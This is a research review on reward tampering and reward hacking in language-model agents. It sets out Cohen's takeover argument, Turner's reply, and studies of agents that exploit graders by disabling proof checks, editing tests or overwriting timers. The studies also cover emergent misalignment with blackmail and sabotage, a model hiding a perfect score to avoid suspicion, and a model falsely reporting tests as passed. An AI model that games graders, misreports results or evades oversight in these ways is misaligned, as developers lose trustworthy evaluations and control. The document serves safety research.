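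The same study reports cheating in 314 of 456 recorded runs, or 69 percent. The researchers selected these runs from more than 31,000, and some came from deliberate attempts to elicit exploits, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often agents normally cheat. The runs are more useful for showing how exploits work. In 110 exploits, the agent used one flaw to get in and another to gain its score. In 106 of these, the two flaws were of different kinds, as when an agent changed the grader's files and then had the score read from a source it controlled.

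The automatic part of this check takes less than two minutes per run and needs no model. Adding the judges that interpret the evidence brings the cost to between $5 and $10 per run, which would be expensive for training that uses many thousands of attempts.

### Whether isolation can keep up

Everitt and colleagues argued in 2021 for removing the incentive to tamper, because they expected a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defenses. The recent results give their argument some support but don't settle it.

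In one case, an agent influenced a grader that ran in a separate environment. The task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. The agent submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that turned off the final check. The grader rebuilt the project from the submitted files, as designed, and gave full marks. In the diagram of a judge, this is the path D → Y → C → R, because the submission itself changed the grading context. Zheng and colleagues also found graders that opened submitted files in a format that can run code, which lets the agent act during grading.

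Engineers can fix both problems, once someone notices them, by supplying the settings themselves and accepting only plain data. The estimate of 82 to 95 percent covers routes that agents had already used, mostly against weaker defenses. An agent that found those routes closed might look for others, much as blocking one exploit of a judge led policies to a different one. The protection also depends on the host and the container software working correctly, and in two of the 178 tasks, agents had exploited the software that controls the container.

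The benchmarks offer some evidence in the other direction. Opus 5.5, the larger model, cheated less than Sonnet 5.5 on the same impossible tasks. But this shows what the models tend to do when they have access to the tests. It doesn't measure whether a more capable model could defeat a well-protected grader if it tried.

During training, isolation also removes the incentive to edit the tests, as in the date-repair example, but a single gap in the isolation can restore that incentive. Developers who rely on isolation therefore have to find the gaps before the policy does, and keep looking as the policy becomes more capable.

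## Whether policies pursue the reward's inputs or drift towards them, 2022 to 2026

A policy that has learned to seek reward may look for gaps in a grader's defenses and try any route that seems likely to raise its score, while one that has learned only habits will mostly repeat the tricks that worked before. In a causal diagram, a path from the decision through the test file to the reward shows that changing the file could raise the reward, but it doesn't show which kind of policy training has produced.

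In 2022, Michael Cohen and his co-authors argued that a sufficiently capable agent would test whether it could control its reward signal, and then take control of it. Alex Turner, by contrast, argued the same year that reward shapes what an agent does without necessarily becoming its goal.

### The number on the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyzes an idealized agent that learns its goal from what it observes. Its designers send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

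In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains input tampering with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1. The number is an accurate measure of how good the world is, so the goal itself is not badly specified. A camera reads the display, and a program passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a "distal" model, in which reward equals the number on the box, or a "proximal" model, in which reward equals the number the camera sees. Both models fit all the data as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

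The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It does not start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with the reward at stake.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control of the signal.
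6. If it can win a contest against less capable opponents, it probably will.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs an experiment, such as holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The agent then does best by controlling what the camera sees for as long as possible. People would shut it down if they noticed, so Cohen concludes from the last two assumptions that its best plan is to take over the world and use the available resources to protect the signal.

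A small calculation shows how the cost of testing matters. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1, and the test costs one step's reward. If the agent gives the proximal model probability p and has n steps left after the test, testing is worthwhile when

0.4pn > 0.6, or n > 1.5/p

At p = 1 percent, the agent would test only if more than 150 steps remained. At p = one in a billion, it would need more than 1.5 billion. With five steps left, it would test only if p were above 30 percent.

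Cohen uses the assumptions to identify agents that should be safe. A chess program has no reason to test where its reward comes from, because the hypothesis that winning produces reward is much simpler than a model of a computer on Earth that reports wins. An agent that maximizes only its next few rewards has too little time to make up the reward it would lose by experimenting. A pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts, avoids drastic new plans.

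One of the interviewers suggested putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to teach the agent that such readings don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some way to mark those readings, such as pressing a button. The proximal model could then become one in which reward equals what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. He thought it worth studying whether such complications could make the agent favor the distal model.

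### What reward strengthens

*2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2025) defends and partly revises Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The earlier essay's central point is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and drop it in the can. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but training has never strengthened any tendency to press it. A robot that cares about clearing trash also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead. The TI-considering agent protects its current reward function for much the same reason.

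The earlier calculation for editable tests and the exposure results for judges support the first part of this argument, because training can reinforce only what a policy already tries.

One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce policies that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded only when trash reaches the can, a policy that pursues clean floors scores as well as one that pursues reward. He also points to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main goal.

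Turner defines a reward optimizer as a model that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. A model that hardcodes test answers has found an unintended solution, but it may not be pursuing the reward signal. Turner says that almost all the reward hacking observed so far is of this kind. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude in stages to modify its own reward function. Claude modified it in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

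### Replies on both sides

Cohen replies that an agent must sometimes learn what its goal is while pursuing it. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to observe something, such as the score, that shows whether it is succeeding. That observation functions as a reward, whatever anyone calls it, and the agent may be able to alter it. He also doubts that a system could become far better than people at earning reward without trying to earn it.

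He thinks evolution is a poor comparison because it is slow and responds only to events that have happened. For example, it has not had time to adapt people to take advantage of sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test policies in imagined situations and discard those that would miss such opportunities.

Cohen's critics reply that an agent can know where reward comes from without wanting the reward. A monk may believe that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse to take it. Someone who wants to win a game may use the score to track their progress, but gain nothing from a fake score. In Cohen's terms, such a player is strongly biased toward the distal model. Cohen accepts that an agent with a large enough bias would behave this way, but thinks designers need to work out how to produce the bias and how to tell when it is missing.

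Turner has withdrawn part of his 2022 argument, which assumed that an agent would form other goals before it learned what reward was. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The models may also have learned the stereotype that smart AI systems always seek reward. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

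Commenters on Turner's post disagree about how much his distinction matters. Some think that models such as OpenAI's reasoning model o3 try to "solve the task" in a sense closer to satisfying the grader than to doing what the user meant. Such a model might tamper with test code without trying to overwrite a reward value in memory. It could still be unsafe for many of the same reasons as a model that seeks the reward signal itself. Others reply that protecting the reward function would become more important if a model did seek that signal.

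The commenters also discuss a model that was told to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zeros. One commenter classifies the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. This kind of tampering doesn't fit easily into Turner's two categories. The model changes what the grader reads, but perhaps only to make the task look finished.

### A route that training never rewarded

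The views differ most clearly about a new way to change a reward input, one that never earned the policy anything during training.

| View | Will the policy use the new route? | What makes this more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Yes, if it is capable and plans far ahead, after testing whether the route works | More capability, a longer horizon and less risk of being stopped |
| Turner | Usually not | Past reward for similar tricks, or ideas about reward learned from text |
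| Commenters who think models try to satisfy the grader | Yes, if it helps the work pass | More training against automated graders |

It is hard to decide between the two views because each is consistent with much of the evidence. Cohen doubts that his argument applies to less advanced agents, since they would be shut down for anything that looked bad. He is therefore not refuted by the fact that Claude Sonnet 5.5 left an editable transcript unchanged. Turner's argument is consistent with a policy repeating any trick that training has rewarded. Results are most informative when a policy goes beyond what it was rewarded for.

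### When learned hacking spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models they had trained on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and then also misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests. They reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehavior "emergent misalignment".

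When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehavior. This method, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable remedy the researchers tested.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings in an open-source environment. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that a model had to cheat to pass, for example by exiting the program before any test ran. The system prompt gave hints about the available cheats. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for only 24 steps of GRPO and repeated each condition four or five times.

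The misalignment score was the average of ten measures. Eight came from conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behavior. The other two came from scenarios that let the model use blackmail to block a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned, while those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

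The researchers then tried changing the model's beliefs before reinforcement learning instead of changing the training prompt. They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and trained the model on them. The model came to describe hacking favorably and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents. The documents had already made the model more likely to misbehave in the blackmail scenario before reinforcement learning, though this doesn't account for the whole difference.

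In another test, the researchers trained models on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, and models that learned to hack then adopted those positions. They conclude that this kind of training can add a new association but has trouble overriding the existing one between hacking and being a bad AI.

These results support Turner's idea that reward strengthens more than the visible action. Models learned to cheat and earned reward for it both with and without the inoculation prompt, but the prompt changed how they generalized. Presumably, it changed what the model associated with cheating, and therefore what the reward strengthened.

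The results fit less well with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that hacking teaches a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this strategy can grow into deception. Inoculated models also learned to exploit the evaluator, but without the wider misbehavior. The strategy may still transfer to other graders, and these measures of misalignment were not designed to detect such transfer.

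The benefit of inoculation is uncertain. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit on the models it tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards what developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing the model's beliefs about the grader. They train two copies of a model on synthetic documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compare how the copies behave. The more the copies differ in line with those claims, the more reward-seeking the model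 is by their definition.

They applied this to intermediate versions of o3, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each version broke it.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
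|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents also claimed that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of whatever the grader rewarded. The later version therefore mostly chose what the grader rewarded over its developers' supposed preference, and often said so in its reasoning.

Sensitivity to the grader also rose during training in 14 coding tests on neutral matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the effect changed little. The later model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, not just to the documents in general.

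Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards had a similar effect. The trained version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is the best evidence here that training can teach more than separate tricks. A model can't have learned a habit for every false belief in the documents, so it must be deciding what to do based partly on what it believes about the grader. Turner's revised view allows for this, because a model that already knows about graders can be rewarded for thinking about them.

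The tests still don't show that a model would tamper with a reward input, because the o3 versions could do what they thought the grader wanted without changing what the grader read. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another goal, such as avoiding further training. Some models also recognize these tests. In one example, gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between users and the grader as a test and sided with the users.

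Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's Mythos system card that comes closer to planning around a grader. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A policy that only repeated whatever raised its score would have no obvious reason to do this. This is only one case, though, and the model may have been avoiding detection for reasons unrelated to reward.

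### Internal states before a hack

Researchers can also look for motives in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A common method is to average the activations from each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and researchers can measure how far the model's activations point along it.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a state they call task badness. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no examples of cheating, and used the difference between the two sets as a direction. They then tracked this direction while Qwen3.6-27B worked on coding problems with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating.

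Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, task badness rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the activations' overall size. It rose by only 0.2 points in runs without cheating. After the model cheated, task badness fell to 0.8 percent by the end of the run. No fixed level triggered cheating, since 73 percent of honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated.

To test whether this state was a cause, the researchers added or subtracted the direction while the model worked. On one problem, a moderate subtraction cut the cheating rate from 97 to 39 percent. The model still identified the tests as impossible but tried honest fixes for longer. On another problem, adding the direction raised the cheating rate from 41 to 87 percent. Doubling the subtraction eliminated cheating on the first problem, but only by impairing the model. In 13 of 20 attempts, it repeatedly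 reported that failed tests had passed.

This pattern looks more like cheating as a last resort than a constant search for reward, but a reward-seeking policy could behave the same way, because each failure is evidence that honest work won't earn the reward. Cheating doesn't always follow repeated failures, since some of Ghosh's agents cheated in their first solution. The pattern also varied by model. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was about as high in honest failures as in runs that cheated, and Gemma-4-31B showed the gradual rise on one benchmark but not on another.

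Wu and Tang compared three directions in the small models they had allowed to rewrite their own tests: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and being aware of evaluation. They built each direction from pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. The shortcut direction tracked hacking most closely. In 97 percent of comparisons, an attempt that hacked had a higher shortcut score than one that didn't, whereas unrelated directions such as formality did little better than chance. They suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as an opportunistic shortcut and less as a strategy aimed at the evaluator. Larger models that reason about graders may differ.

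They also used the shortcut score in training, lowering the reward for attempts whose score was above their group's average. This makes the policy's activations a reward input. Attempts with below-average scores gain no extra reward, which limits the incentive to suppress the score. But a policy could still avoid the penalty by learning to hack with a low shortcut score.

### An experiment that could separate the views

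A better test would compare how models with different training histories respond to a new, harmless way to alter a reward input. For example, a grader could time a program and multiply the result by a correction factor for slow machines, which it reads from a text file in the workspace. Lowering the factor would make any program look faster.

The researchers would start with copies of one model and train them differently:

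- without reinforcement learning
- against graders that the policy can't exploit
- against weak tests that reward special-casing
- with test files that the policy can edit

Researchers could train further copies of the model on the exploitable tasks with an inoculation prompt. They would leave the correction factor out of all training, then introduce it and record whether each model changed it before any reward could reinforce the change.

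If Turner is right, the models that learned to edit tests should use the file most, and those trained against secure graders should rarely touch it. Cohen's argument implies that a sufficiently capable model would use it even after training against secure graders. Such a model should also experiment first, by changing the factor and checking whether its score changes. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite their tests from the first training step, which shows that earlier training can produce the first attempts. The comparison must therefore include a copy without the new training.

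The experiment could also distinguish a policy that pursues passing from one that pursues reward. In one version, the program would be too slow to pass unless the model changed the factor. In the second, it would already have passed and a lower factor would only increase the reward, so a policy that only pursues passing would have no reason to change the file. Some copies should get a file that the grader ignores, to show how often models edit it by accident.

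Models might recognize the file as a trap, so the researchers could use synthetic documents to teach them what the grader reads, as Højmark and colleagues did, and leave that information out of the prompt. They would also need to vary task difficulty, because otherwise a model that used the file only after many failures could look like one that had sought reward from the start.
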